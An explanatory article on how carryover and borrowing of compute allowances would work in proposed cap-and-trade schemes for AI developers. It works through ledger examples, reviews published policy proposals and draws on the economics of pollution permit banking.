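# Carryover and borrowing of compute allowances for AI developers

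## What compute allowances, carryover and borrowing are

A compute allowance is a legal right to use a set amount of computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) in a set period, usually a year. Engineers measure compute, the work that AI chips do, in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) or chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). A government could limit AI developers' compute use by setting a total for the year, called the cap, dividing it into allowances, and requiring every developer to hold enough allowances to cover its use. Governments already limit air pollution and greenhouse gases this way, in systems called cap-and-trade.

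Any such scheme needs a rule for allowances that a developer still holds when the year ends. They can expire, or the law can let the developer keep them for a later year, which is called carryover (economists call it banking). With borrowing, the developer uses some of a later year's allowances now and has fewer when that year comes. The choice matters for AI because compute use is uneven. A developer may spend months on small experiments and then use tens of thousands of chips at once for a training run, the long computation that produces or substantially extends a model.

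### Why compute is a usable target

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is easier to regulate than other inputs to AI. Anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, and regulators cannot recall it. Chips take up space, use power and do a finite amount of work per second, so one user's computation displaces another's, and whoever holds the chips can deny others access. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, which makes it hard to hide, though Sastry, Heim and colleagues acknowledge that someone could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant.

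Compute is also easy to count. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an opinion essay by Christoph on the World Economic Forum's website, describes it as already "metered, logged and billed".

AI compute also involves few firms. In 2024, TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, on machines that only ASML builds, and Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data-centre chips of this type. Buyers are nearly as concentrated. Hindustan Times' *AI compute is the new oil—and needs a new market* describes a handful of giant cloud providers and leading AI companies striking deals worth tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. A regulator would therefore have few large accounts to check. But a market in allowances would also have few large traders, and any one of them with a large stockpile of saved, unused allowances might be able to move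 the price.

Finally, frontier developers need compute. According to figures cited by Sastry and colleagues, the compute used for notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2023, while chip performance per dollar doubled only every two years or more. Most of the growth came from buying more chips. A cap on compute would restrict a resource that developers want much more of each year.

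Compute is still a proxy for harm. Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm", and Sastry and colleagues point to two problems that measuring compute would miss. Algorithms improve, so the same compute yields a better model later, and some narrow models are dangerous without needing much compute.

### How a scheme would run

The regulator first sets the cap for a compliance period, at the end of which each developer must hold allowances equal to its compute use. It then auctions the allowances or issues them for free. One free method from emissions trading, called grandfathering, multiplies a company's past emissions by a factor below one. Applied to compute, a factor of 0.8 would give a developer with past use of 125 units an allowance of 100. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) describes grandfathering but chooses benchmarking for AI, which multiplies the number of operations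 a developer performs by a standard amount of power per operation. Both methods tie a developer's allowances to its own use, which can undermine a carryover rule. If the regulator bases allowances on last year's use, a developer receives fewer the next year for every unit it leaves unused, so it has a reason to use compute just to protect its allocation. A fixed baseline or an auction avoids this problem.

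Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how an AI company's compute use could be metered. The company would log the chip-hours of every job, convert hours on different chips into one unit (such as hours on an H100), sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* goes partway toward this by giving a snapshot of how the company allocates its own compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, observes that the obvious way to cheat is to do the forbidden work on chips that the auditors cannot see.

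Dean and Larsen think that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6%, even against companies that try to cheat. Whether 6% is tolerable depends partly on the carryover rule. Suppose a developer with 100 allowances uses 76 units and reports 70. The false report leaves it with six extra allowances, which are worth money only if it can save or sell them.

During the period, developers buy and sell allowances among themselves. At the end, each developer surrenders, or hands in, allowances to match its metered use, and the regulator cancels them. Carryover and borrowing are rules about which allowances the regulator accepts at surrender. Every allowance is marked with its year of issue. Under plain expiry, the regulator accepts only the current year's allowances. Under carryover it also accepts allowances from earlier years, and under borrowing it also accepts those from later years.

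A developer with too few allowances to cover its compute pays a penalty. The penalty has to be higher than the price of the missing allowances, or paying it becomes the cheaper way to comply. If the regulator also deducts the shortfall from the developer's next issue, the developer has in effect borrowed allowances at a high price.

### Four things a scheme could limit

"Compute" is too broad a word to write into a law. A scheme could limit all computation on a developer's chips, only the compute used for research and training, only the compute that serves customers (as Bornstein and Bedi choose), or the size of any single training run.

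Whether a limit covers all compute or only research and training makes a large difference in practice. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical company, research aimed at more capable models takes 64% of compute, serving customers takes 19%, and 7% stands idle. Under a limit on total compute, a surge in customer demand uses some of the allowances that the developer meant for training. Under a limit on research and training, the developer can serve as many customers as it likes and earn money from chips that it may not use for research. Enforcing the narrower limit, however, requires separating research and training from serving customers. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no precise definition of research that advances capabilities, and some of what a model writes for customers becomes training data for the next model.

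Carryover has a clear meaning for the first three targets, because each is an amount per period. A developer that was allowed 100 and used 70 has 30 over. (A limit written as a percentage of the developer's compute needs converting into an amount first, since ten percent of this year's chips and ten percent of next year's are different quantities.)

A compute ceiling on each training run creates no unused allowance to carry over. For example, the draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, by Andrea Miotti and a co-author, would ban AI systems above a fixed amount of compute. Under such a rule, a developer may train any number of models up to the ceiling, and no run uses up an allowance. Letting the developer add the unused compute from a small run to its next one would defeat the ceiling's purpose, which is to prevent any system above that size from existing.

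A law could let developers save their yearly allowances freely but also set a ceiling on the compute used in any single run, so that no developer could spend all its savings on one very large run.

### A small ledger

Suppose a developer receives 100 units a year and uses 70 in year one. The table shows what it could use afterwards, assuming it neither buys nor sells allowances and uses everything available to it in year two. In the row for borrowing alone, the 30 units left from year one expire.

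| Rule | Available in year two | Left for year three | Most it can use over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | 100 | 100 | 270 |
| Carryover | 130 | 100 | 300 |
| Borrowing 20 from year three | 120 | 80 | 270 |
| Carryover and borrowing together | 150 | 80 | 300 |

Borrowing lets a developer use compute earlier but does not increase the total, provided that the developer returns what it borrowed. Carryover lets the developer use 30 units that would otherwise have expired, but the developer's total use still cannot exceed the 300 units that the regulator issued. Both rules allow use in a single year to exceed that year's limit. If ten such developers each save 30 units, together they can use 1,300 units in year two against a cap of 1,000.

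Suppose the developer wants to do a 140-unit training run entirely within year two. Under expiry, it must buy 40 units from somebody else. With carryover, it is 10 units short. With both carryover and borrowing, it can do the run, but has only 10 units left for everything else that year. Even under expiry, a run that starts in the middle of year two and ends in the middle of year three might draw 70 units from each year's allowance, so the developer wouldn't need to buy any for it. The value of carryover therefore depends on how long runs last compared with the compliance period.

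Next year's opening balance equals this year's opening balance, plus this year's issue, minus this year's use. Expiry resets any surplus to zero, carryover keeps it, and borrowing lets the balance fall below zero, down to some limit. A multi-year compute budget sets one total for several years and leaves the timing to the developer. The balance can then go as far above or below zero as the total permits, as long as it is not negative at the end. For this developer, a three-year budget would be 300 units.

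Regulators can also reduce the value of allowances moved between years by setting an exchange ratio, the number of saved or borrowed allowances that count as one in the year of use. At a ratio of 1.25, the 30 saved units cover only 24 units of compute in year two, and borrowing 20 units reduces the year-three allowance by 25.

### Allowances, chips and two prices

An unused allowance stays on the register and can be used later, but the chip time it would have covered is lost. Saving allowances therefore adds no computing capacity. A developer with 130 allowances in year two but chips that can do only 110 units of work will again have 20 left over, unless it can rent more chips.

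Saving allowances can also be costly. Under a limit on total compute, a developer that owns chips for 100 units and uses 70 has paid for hardware that earns nothing, unless it rents the spare chips to a firm with its own allowances. Unused chips also lose value as better ones appear. Sastry and colleagues make this objection to a different scheme, in which a government would buy up AI chips and release them slowly. Deliberate saving may therefore be less common than accidental saving, which happens when a run starts late or customers fail to appear.

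A saved allowance may become more useful over time. If the law counts chip-hours without adjusting for chip speed, an hour saved today and used in three years will probably run on a faster chip and do more operations. Counting in FLOP, or in equivalent hours on a reference chip, prevents this. But better algorithms would still let the same number of operations produce a more capable model.

The compute price is what it costs to rent or run the chips. It can rise even for old hardware. Westenberg reports in *Is Compute the New Oil?* that Amazon's cloud business raised one of its hourly rates for an H100 from $5.19 to $5.97 between August and October 2026. The allowance price is what the right to use the compute sells for. No such price exists today because there are no allowances. If renting a chip for an hour cost $6 and the allowance for that hour cost $2, an hour of regulated work would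 cost $8. In Bornstein and Bedi's model, a developer's use of compute likewise depends on the sum of the two prices, since each operation uses up an allowance the developer could have sold.

Allowance prices and chip rents can move in opposite directions. If the cap is so generous that developers cannot use all their allowances, and they have no reason to save them, an allowance is worth almost nothing even when chips are expensive. If the cap is tight and chips become plentiful, rents fall while developers bid up the price of allowances. Data on chip rents is therefore a poor guide to how an allowance market would behave, and the rents themselves are hard to observe. The US derivatives regulator calls compute pricing fragmented and opaque in a request for comment from August 2026, according to Mondaq's *CFTC Seeks Comment On Listing Of Compute Derivatives*. Exchanges plan to list futures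 on chip rental prices, which were still awaiting approval in November, according to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*. Those contracts would let a developer hedge the cost of chips but would not give it the right to use them under a cap.

### No scheme in force

No country appears to run a compute allowance scheme as of early December 2026. News coverage since September describes bills, essays and voluntary promises, but most of it is about the United States, so another country could have a little-noticed rule.

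The existing measures and proposals closest to compute allowances don't give developers a quantity they could save. The Ban Superintelligence Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require AI companies to get a federal licence for advanced development, as The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* reports. Such a licence determines whether a company may do the work at all. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) covers a proposed safety cutoff at about a hundredth of the compute behind leading models. A cutoff determines which models the rules apply to and doesn't ration compute. Companies that signed a White House accord have agreed to hire outside auditors and set up internal controls, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Anthropic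 has delayed the main training stage of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports, but that was the company's own decision. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, wrote on 1 December that the shape of Congress's effort on AI was still unclear.

Nobody has observed AI developers saving or borrowing allowances, so any judgement has to rely on theory and evidence from other markets. The first question is whether freedom over timing makes it cheaper to stay within a given total of compute, and by how much. The second is whether it stabilises prices, since a stockpile of allowances can cushion a shock to spending but can also depress prices for years. The third is how well it suits training runs, which depends on how large and irregular the runs are relative to the yearly issue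 of allowances. The fourth and hardest is whether it increases risk. A cap exists because somebody thinks that too much compute too soon is dangerous, and the 1,300 units in year two may be exactly what it was meant to prevent.

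## What AI policy proposals say about unused allowances

Bornstein and Bedi's cap-and-trade scheme lets companies save unused allowances. It appears to be the only published proposal for limiting AI compute that includes an explicit rule for them. Other proposals either set a total per period without such a rule or use limits that produce no leftover amount. None of them seems to provide for borrowing or for a multi-year compute budget.

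### Saving in an efficiency scheme

Bornstein and Bedi want AI companies to use less power, so that they pollute less and smaller firms can compete. Their scheme applies to companies above a set number of operations and covers only inference, the computation that answers customers' requests. Written as a formula, their benchmarking rule gives each company's allowances for the year:

A = O × B × C

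O is the company's output, measured in operations. B is the benchmark, the power that an efficient company needs per operation. C is an assistance factor, normally 1, which the regulator can raise for a company that runs on clean energy or lower for one that broke the rules the year before. Since the allowances are in units of power, the number of operations they cover, F, depends on the company's own power use per operation, E:

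F = A / E

Suppose a company does 1,000 units of computation, the benchmark is 1 unit of power for each, and C is 1. The company receives 1,000 allowances. If it needs only 0.8 units of power per unit of computation, those allowances cover 1,250 units of computation. If it still does only 1,000, it uses 800 allowances and has 200 left to sell or save.

In this scheme, a surplus comes mainly from efficiency. A company that loses customers also receives fewer allowances, unless the regulator measures output with a delay. Bornstein and Bedi give the European Union's two-year rolling average as an example.

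Companies may keep unused allowances, with no expiry date, no limit on how many they can save and no exchange ratio. They cannot borrow from future allowances, because a company that uses more than it holds faces a harsh penalty.

Bornstein and Bedi give a one-megawatt allowance as an example but don't address a problem with the unit. A megawatt is a rate of energy use, and a company cannot save a rate. The allowance has to stand for an amount of energy, such as one megawatt for a whole year (8,760 megawatt-hours), before a company can carry any of it over.

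Like a saved chip-hour, a saved energy allowance covers more computation as technology improves. The 200 allowances in the example cover 250 units of computation today, but would cover 500 if the company halved its power use per operation. Bornstein and Bedi report that Google has cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold. Emissions per prompt are not the same as power per operation, but a cut of that size suggests that the growth in computation could be large. That growth is harmless if the aim is to limit electricity use, but it would be a serious flaw in a scheme meant to limit compute itself.

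### What the equilibrium result covers

Bornstein and Bedi also prove that companies use less compute under their scheme. In their model, a company chooses a number of operations, x, to balance performance against cost. Imperfect performance costs it 1/x^k, where k determines how quickly extra compute helps, and each operation costs a. The company's best choice without the scheme is

x = (k / a)^(1/(k+1))

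Under the scheme, the company can buy or sell the right to an operation at a price b. Each operation now costs a + b, and the best choice becomes

x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

This is smaller whenever b is above zero. With k equal to 1, a chip cost of $6 and an allowance price of $2, the company uses about 13% less compute.

In their proof, Bornstein and Bedi analyse a single year and leave out banking, so a company in their model sells every allowance it doesn't use. They also take the price b as given. The company's allocation, F, doesn't appear in the formula for x and determines only how much the company buys or sells. In a real market, saving would affect compute use through the price, since companies that hold allowances back leave fewer for sale.

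Another problem with the proof is that it treats F as fixed, while under the allocation formula F rises with the company's output. Because doing more work earns more allowances, combining the two formulas gives a cost per operation of a + b(1 − BC/E). For a company at the benchmark, with C equal to 1, the second term is zero, so the scheme doesn't reduce its use of compute. A company more efficient than the benchmark would have a reason to use more. Measuring output with a delay would weaken this effect but not remove it. The regulator would also issue more allowances as companies did more work, so the total that companies could stockpile would have no fixed upper limit.

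Bornstein and Bedi leave training out of their scheme because they fear that a cap on all AI development would be "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research". But saving allowances would matter most for training, because a single run can use so many operations. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that training a leading model takes close to 10²⁷ operations, about as many as a company with OpenAI's traffic uses in a year of serving customers. With training left out, saved allowances would mostly help a company through a surge in customer demand.

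The paper later appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, as a position paper titled *We Need AI Efficiency Incentives for Accessibility and Sustainability*. Its abstract calls for both research into market-based methods and their adoption. The saving rule is best read as a subject for that research, since it comes from emissions trading and nobody has yet analysed it for AI.

### Permits for high-stakes training runs

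In the essay on carbon markets, Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, proposes a scheme that does cover training. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, based on compute and other signs of capability, and cap the total compute for those runs in each period. Developers would need permits for these runs and could trade the permits with each other. Independent evaluations of a developer's safeguards would set a multiplier on the number of permits it needs. For example, a 100-unit run would need 80 permits at a multiplier of 0.8 and 150 at a multiplier of 1.5.

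Christoph notes that the European carbon market began with too many permits and a price crash, but proposes no rule for unused permits. Such a rule matters more in this scheme than it would in one covering inference, because a developer needs these permits only for its largest training runs.

Suppose the cap is 300 units a year and three developers each want to do a 200-unit run every two years. Together they need 600 units over two years, which is exactly what the regulator issues. If all three are ready in year two and permits expire annually, the first year's 300 permits are lost and only one run can go ahead. With carryover all three can, but high-stakes training in year two is then double the cap. Expiry would give the developers a reason to stagger their runs, since permits would be cheap in the quiet year. Whether they could do so depends on how freely they can choose when to train.

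The regulator would also have to decide which multiplier applies to saved permits. If it uses the one in force when the run takes place, 120 saved permits cover 150 units of compute at a multiplier of 0.8 but only 80 units at 1.5. A developer with saved permits would therefore lose compute if it let its safeguards weaken. If the multiplier were fixed at purchase, a developer could buy permits after a good evaluation and spend them on a riskier model, so the first rule is better for safety.

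### Limits set as shares of compute

A limit can also be a percentage. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, suggests minimum shares for two uses of an AI company's compute. For example, at least 70% would go to serving outside customers and at least 25% to safety research whose code and results the company publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.

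Outside auditors with extensive access would check the split. Because of the publication rule, they would not have to decide which research counts as safety research. A company that used this compute to improve its models would be using its own compute for results that also benefit its competitors. The AI Futures Project would begin with a safety minimum of about 5% and raise it if the arrangement worked. In its modelling, it assumes that the published research still advances capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would.

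Under a percentage limit, a company can have an unused amount to save only if the regulator measures the share over a period longer than a day, and the AI Futures Project doesn't specify a period. Otherwise, a company that uses 3% of its compute for capabilities research on Monday still has a limit of 5% on Tuesday.

The period makes a large difference. If a company runs 100,000 chips all year, five percent of its annual compute is 1,825,000 chip-days. The table shows how quickly the company could use them.

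| How the regulator measures the shares | Most chips available for capabilities research at once | Days needed to use the year's amount |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 5,000 | 365 |
| Customer share every day, safety share as a yearly average | 30,000 | 61 |
| Both as yearly averages | 100,000 | 18 |

Averaging only the 5% limit would have no effect, because daily minimums of 70% and 25% would still leave only 5% each day. The regulator has to average at least one of the minimums too. If it averages both, the company could instead train on 20,000 chips for three months and meet its minimums over the rest of the year. Averaging also reduces the compute lost to delays. A developer that postpones a run by six weeks, as Anthropic has done voluntarily, loses 210,000 chip-days under the daily rule but none under the yearly average, if it can still complete the run before the year ends.

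A yearly average allows borrowing as well as saving. The company could put all its chips into a training run in January and make up the customer and safety shares afterwards. If it went bankrupt in June, it would never make them up. A fast-growing company could also base the size of its January run on chips that it expects to install by December. To permit saving without borrowing, the regulator could require that capabilities research never exceed 5% of all the compute used since 1 January. An 18-day run using every chip would then have to wait until mid-December.

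A calendar-year average creates another loophole. The company could use all its chips for the last 18 days of December and the first 18 days of January, using two years' research compute in 36 consecutive days. Applying the limit to every 365-day period, whatever day it starts on, would close this loophole.

The AI Futures Project criticises constant percentage limits because they slow progress mostly at lower capability levels. It would prefer to slow progress later, once AI is more dangerous. Averaging would work against this preference by letting developers save research compute for that later period.

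The group's preferred long-term rule would limit risk directly, for example to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. The group suggests setting the monthly maximum somewhat above the target average, because the early months would probably carry less risk. This is the closest the proposal comes to flexibility over time, and it applies to risk rather than compute.

### Ceilings on single runs

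Several proposals for international agreements limit the size of each training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that four specify a number for the limit, while the other four focus on verification and leave it unspecified.

The four proposals are a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre (2023), and the "pause button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025).

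| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP (monitoring) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP (licence) |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP (licence) |

The highest ceiling is a thousand times the lowest. Classifying Al Ramiah and colleagues' figure as a ban is also debatable, since they describe 10²⁵ FLOP as an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny.

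A developer can't carry unused compute under a ceiling over to its next model, but may be able to use it to improve the same one. Aguirre's counting rules add the compute used for fine-tuning to the compute used for the model's original training. A model trained with 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP therefore has 2 × 10²⁶ left under his ceiling, with no deadline for using it. Scher and colleagues set a separate and much lower limit of 10²³ FLOP on such later training.

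If a developer trains a smaller model on a larger model's output, Aguirre also counts the compute used for the larger model. This stops a developer from splitting one large project into several small ones that each look permissible. A yearly allowance scheme wouldn't need this rule to enforce its total, because every operation would use up allowances, whichever model it was for.

Some of the agreements also limit computing speed. Koopmanschap and Barten list strict limits of 10¹⁹ FLOP per second for Miotti and colleagues and 10²⁰ for Aguirre, whose limit applies to running models. A speed limit on training clusters would be useful alongside carryover because it would restrict how fast a developer could use saved allowances. A cluster limited to 10¹⁹ FLOP per second can do only about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, however many allowances its owner has saved.

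### Budgets, quotas and permits to build

A few other proposals involve amounts that a developer could leave unused. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) considers a cap on the total number of operations that a researcher or company may use in a period, with a budget that "could be reset at regular intervals". A reset suggests that unused compute expires, though the wording doesn't rule out carryover.

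The paper calculates what fraction of a catalogue of past algorithmic innovations developers could have produced under compute caps of different sizes. Many of the innovations needed so little compute that caps alone seem unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and even doubling a cap changes the fraction relatively little. A developer that doubled one year's budget by saving unused allowances might therefore discover few extra algorithms. The finding doesn't apply to large training runs, where doubling the budget allows a run twice the size.

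Al Ramiah and colleagues include "compute usage quotas" in a list of rules that governments could write, but they don't describe what would happen to unused allowances. They also want an expert panel to revise compute thresholds regularly, because better algorithms make the same amount of compute more dangerous. If governments revised quotas for the same reason, they would need to revise saved allowances too. For example, if the panel halved new quotas because each operation now achieved twice as much, allowances saved before the cut would keep their full value unless the regulator counted two of them as one new allowance.

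The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* includes a cap-and-trade system for building chips and robots. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), which quotes the plan, governments would sell permits to the highest bidder and companies could trade them freely. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary on the scenario, quotes a limit of fourfold annual growth in production, but a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox gives one doubling a year. It is unclear from the quoted passages whether an unused permit remains valid.

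A permit to build a chip differs from a compute allowance because a company uses the permit once and can then run the chip for years. Saving the permit means building the chip later. The faster the cap grows, the less difference saving can make. If governments issue 100 permits in one year and 400 in the next, companies that save all of the first year's permits can build 25% more chips in the second year than that year's permits alone would allow. The increase is 50% if the number of permits issued doubles, and 100% if it stays constant.

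## Economic theory of saving and borrowing allowances

The proposals above rarely explain why a developer would save an allowance or how saving would affect the price. Economists worked out both for pollution permits in the 1990s, after the United States let power stations save permits to emit sulphur dioxide. Their reasoning applies to any fixed supply of tradable rights that remain valid over time, if the holders want to make money.

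### How saving and borrowing shape the price

Suppose an allowance sells for $100 today, everyone expects it to sell for $120 next year, and money earns 10% interest. A developer that sells now will have $110 next year, while one that waits will have $120, so developers save their allowances. Saving raises today's price by leaving fewer allowances for this year, and lowers next year's price by adding to that year's supply. Saving stops being profitable once next year's price is only 10% above today's. If developers instead expected today's $100 allowance to sell for only $105 next year, they would use or sell their saved allowances and, where the law allowed it, borrow.

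When firms can save and borrow allowances freely, the price rises at the rate of interest. Economists call this pattern Hotelling's rule, after Harold Hotelling's work on oil and minerals. A saved allowance, like oil left in the ground, earns its owner nothing unless its price rises. Rubin (1996) derived the result for pollution permits in *A Model of Intertemporal Emission Trading, Banking, and Borrowing*. In the same year, Cronshaw and Kruse studied saving without borrowing in *Regulated firms in pollution permit markets with banking* and found that firms will save permits if the price rises at the rate of interest but not if it rises more slowly.

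Without borrowing, the price can rise more slowly than interest. Schennach (1998), in *The Economics of Pollution Permit Banking in the Context of Title IV*, gives a condition that covers both cases. Slightly rearranged, it is:

P₁ = P₂ / (1 + r) + λ

P₁ is this year's price, P₂ is the price developers expect next year, and r is the interest rate. The last term, λ, is zero while developers hold a stockpile, so the price rises at the rate of interest. When the stockpile is empty, λ can be positive, and the price then rises more slowly or falls. Schennach interprets λ as the amount firms would save if they could borrow one of next year's permits to use now.

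Firms build up a stockpile when the price of allowances would rise faster than the interest rate if allowances expired each year, because the cap is tightening or demand is growing. Schennach's main example is a cap that drops once, on a date everyone knows. Firms save allowances before the drop, use some of their savings each year afterwards, and eventually run out. A compute cap might lead to a stockpile even without tightening. Developers' demand for compute has grown so quickly that under a flat cap they would probably expect allowance prices to rise much faster than the interest rate. If the cap grew as fast as demand, they would have little reason to save.

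The relevant interest rate is the holder's own cost of capital. A start-up whose investors demand 25% a year will sell allowances that a rich company would hold for a return of 10%. Unless the law lets only developers own allowances, saved allowances will tend to end up with whoever can finance them most cheaply.

The rule also assumes that the scheme will continue. *Modelling Multi-Period Carbon Markets Using Singular Forward Backward SDEs* (Chassagneux, Chotai and Crisan, 2020) treats an allowance as worthless on the scheme's last day if total emissions are below the cap. If a compute law were due to lapse at the end of 2030, developers would have a reason to use all their saved allowances before then.

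### A two-year example

Suppose the regulator issues 100 units of allowances a year to the whole industry, which has enough chips to use much more. When the industry uses q units in a normal year, the right to use the last unit is worth 200 − q after chip costs. In a busy year, it is worth 260 − q. Under competition, the allowance price equals this value.

If allowances expire, the industry uses 100 units each year. The price is 100 in the normal year and 160 in the busy one.

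Now suppose developers can save, there is no interest, and the busy year comes second. Developers save 30 units, using 70 in the first year and 130 in the second, and the price is 130 in both. The 30 units would have been worth an average of 115 each in the normal year, or 3,450 in total. In the busy year they are worth an average of 145 each, or 4,350 in total, so saving them adds 900 in value.

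If the busy year comes first, developers have no savings to use. The price falls from 160 in the first year to 100 in the second, and λ is 60. Borrowing 30 units from the second year would bring both prices to 130 and produce the same gain of 900.

| Rule and interest rate | Busy year | Use in each year | Price in each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Second | 100, 100 | 100, 160 |
| Saving, no interest | Second | 70, 130 | 130, 130 |
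| Saving, 10% interest | Second | 76, 124 | 124, 136 |
| Saving, no interest | First | 100, 100 | 160, 100 |
| Borrowing, no interest | First | 130, 70 | 130, 130 |
| Borrowing, 10% interest | First | 136, 64 | 124, 136 |

Interest encourages developers to use their allowances earlier. At a 10% interest rate, they save only about 24 units for a busy second year but borrow about 36 for a busy first year. Even if both years were normal, they would borrow about five units from the second if they could.

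The gain of 900 goes to developers and their customers and excludes any harm from using 130 units in one year. According to a survey by Hasegawa and Salant (2015), *The Dynamics of Pollution Permits*, Kling and Rubin showed that the timing firms prefer is usually wrong for society if harm depends on each year's use.

### Surprises need a stockpile

Developers in the example knew which year would be busy. Suppose instead that they expect two normal years, hold no savings and cannot borrow. If the first year turns out busy, the price rises from 100 to 160. If it turns out slack, with the last unit worth only 140 − q, the price would fall to 40 if unused allowances expired. With carryover, developers save 30 units and the price falls only to 70. An upward shock therefore moves the price by 60, and a downward shock of the same size by 30. Schennach describes this asymmetry for pollution permits,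 which arises because firms can save more when demand is low but can use only what they already have when demand is high.

A large enough stockpile removes the asymmetry. Suppose the industry starts with 60 saved units. If it expects two normal years, it plans to use 130 units in each, at a price of 70. If the first year turns out busy, it uses 160 units that year and 100 the next, and the price is 100 in both. The shock raises the price by 30 instead of 60 because developers spread its effect over two years.

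Fell, MacKenzie and Pizer (2012), in *Prices versus Quantities versus Bankable Quantities*, derive a general formula for this effect. If the stockpile lasts n years, counting the current one, and interest is zero, the share of a shock that reaches today's price is

(1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρⁿ⁻¹) / n

where ρ is the fraction of a shock that remains a year later. The formula assumes that firms know when the stockpile will run out.

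| Years the stockpile lasts | One-off shock (ρ = 0) | Fading shock (ρ = 0.8) | Permanent shock (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| 5 | 20% | 67% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 45% | 100% |

Carryover works well when a training run slips from one year to the next, because the delay is close to a one-off shock. But if a discovery permanently makes large runs more profitable, developers will want the extra allowances just as much next year, so they gain nothing by spreading the shock, and the price rises by the full amount.

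Firms save some permits in case of a surprise, but perhaps not many. Fell and colleagues simulated a US carbon market with the same number of permits each year and no borrowing. Firms saved permits only when a favourable shock pushed the price down by more than 20%, and the standard deviation of the shocks was barely 10% of the initial price. Firms therefore tend to build a useful stockpile only if they have another reason to save, such as a cap that they expect to tighten.

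### One developer's shock and an industry-wide shock

Trade between developers can absorb some shocks without any saving. Suppose ten equal developers each receive 10 of the industry's 100 units. If one has a busy year while the other nine have normal ones, it buys about five units from the rest, and the price rises from 100 to 106. If all ten have a busy year, none wants to sell and the price rises to 160. Trade cannot help in that case, so the industry needs allowances from another year or a higher cap.

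With only three equal developers, one developer's busy year would raise the price to 120. The fewer developers there are, the more a shock to one resembles an industry-wide shock. Frontier AI has few large developers, and they share many shocks, such as a chip shortage or a surge in investor funding. Trade would therefore probably do less to absorb shocks, and carryover more, than in a market with thousands of power stations.

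Trade also works less smoothly in practice than in these calculations. *Trading Frictions in Dynamic Cap-and-Trade Markets* (Borri, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines 2.8 million transactions in the European Union's carbon market. In a typical year, 37% of regulated companies did not trade. Companies had to surrender allowances in April, and their net purchases that month were nearly eighteen times the typical level in other months. In the years after 2008, the price rose by about 9% on average in April. In the paper's model, which was fitted to the data, splitting companies into four groups with different deadlines cut the expected April price rise by about 58%. The 37% figure may overstate the problem, because when a group of companies trades through one subsidiary, the others count as non-traders. AI developers would also be larger than most of these companies and better able to employ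 traders, but they would have fewer firms to trade with.

### How saved allowances bring future news forward

If developers can save allowances, today's price depends on what they expect to happen later. In the earlier example with a busy second year, developers save 30 units and pay 130 in both years. Suppose the government announces during the first year that it will cut the second year's cap from 100 to 80. Developers now save 40 units, and the price rises to 140 immediately. Their first-year compute use falls from 70 to 60, although that year's cap hasn't changed. If unused allowances expired each year, the announcement would have no effect until the second year.

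Expectations of looser rules have the opposite effect. If developers believe that the government will double the second year's cap, they stop saving allowances, so the first year's price falls to 100 and compute use that year rises from 70 to 100. This happens even if the belief rests on a rumour and the government never changes the cap.

Pizer and Prest (2016), in a draft of *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, treat this link with the future as an advantage. In their model, firms learn about costs and benefits before the government does, and the government revises its policy one period later. Firms anticipate the revision and adjust straight away. If the government sets policy to maximise expected net benefits, permits that firms can move between periods can achieve the best possible outcome and always do better than a fixed price. Under a compute cap, developers might see from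 their own tests that their models were becoming dangerous. They would then expect a tighter cap and save allowances before the regulator had the evidence.

This argument assumes that governments set policy efficiently and that firms predict it accurately. The published version of *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating* (2020) concludes that the advantage shifts back towards fixed prices if either condition fails. Both seem likely to fail for AI at present, when developers can't be sure whether a future government would tighten a compute cap or abolish it.

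### Carryover compared with fixed prices

A regulator that wanted a steady price could charge a fee for each unit of compute instead of setting a cap. In the example, a fee of 130 leads developers to use 70 units in a normal year and 130 in a busy one, whichever comes first. Over one year of each kind, the fee produces the same gain of 900 as saving or borrowing. But over two busy years in a row, developers would use 260 units, whereas a cap would have allowed 200.

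Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 when a fee is better than a fixed yearly cap. Fell and colleagues restate his formula:

Δ = σ² / (2c²) × (c − b)

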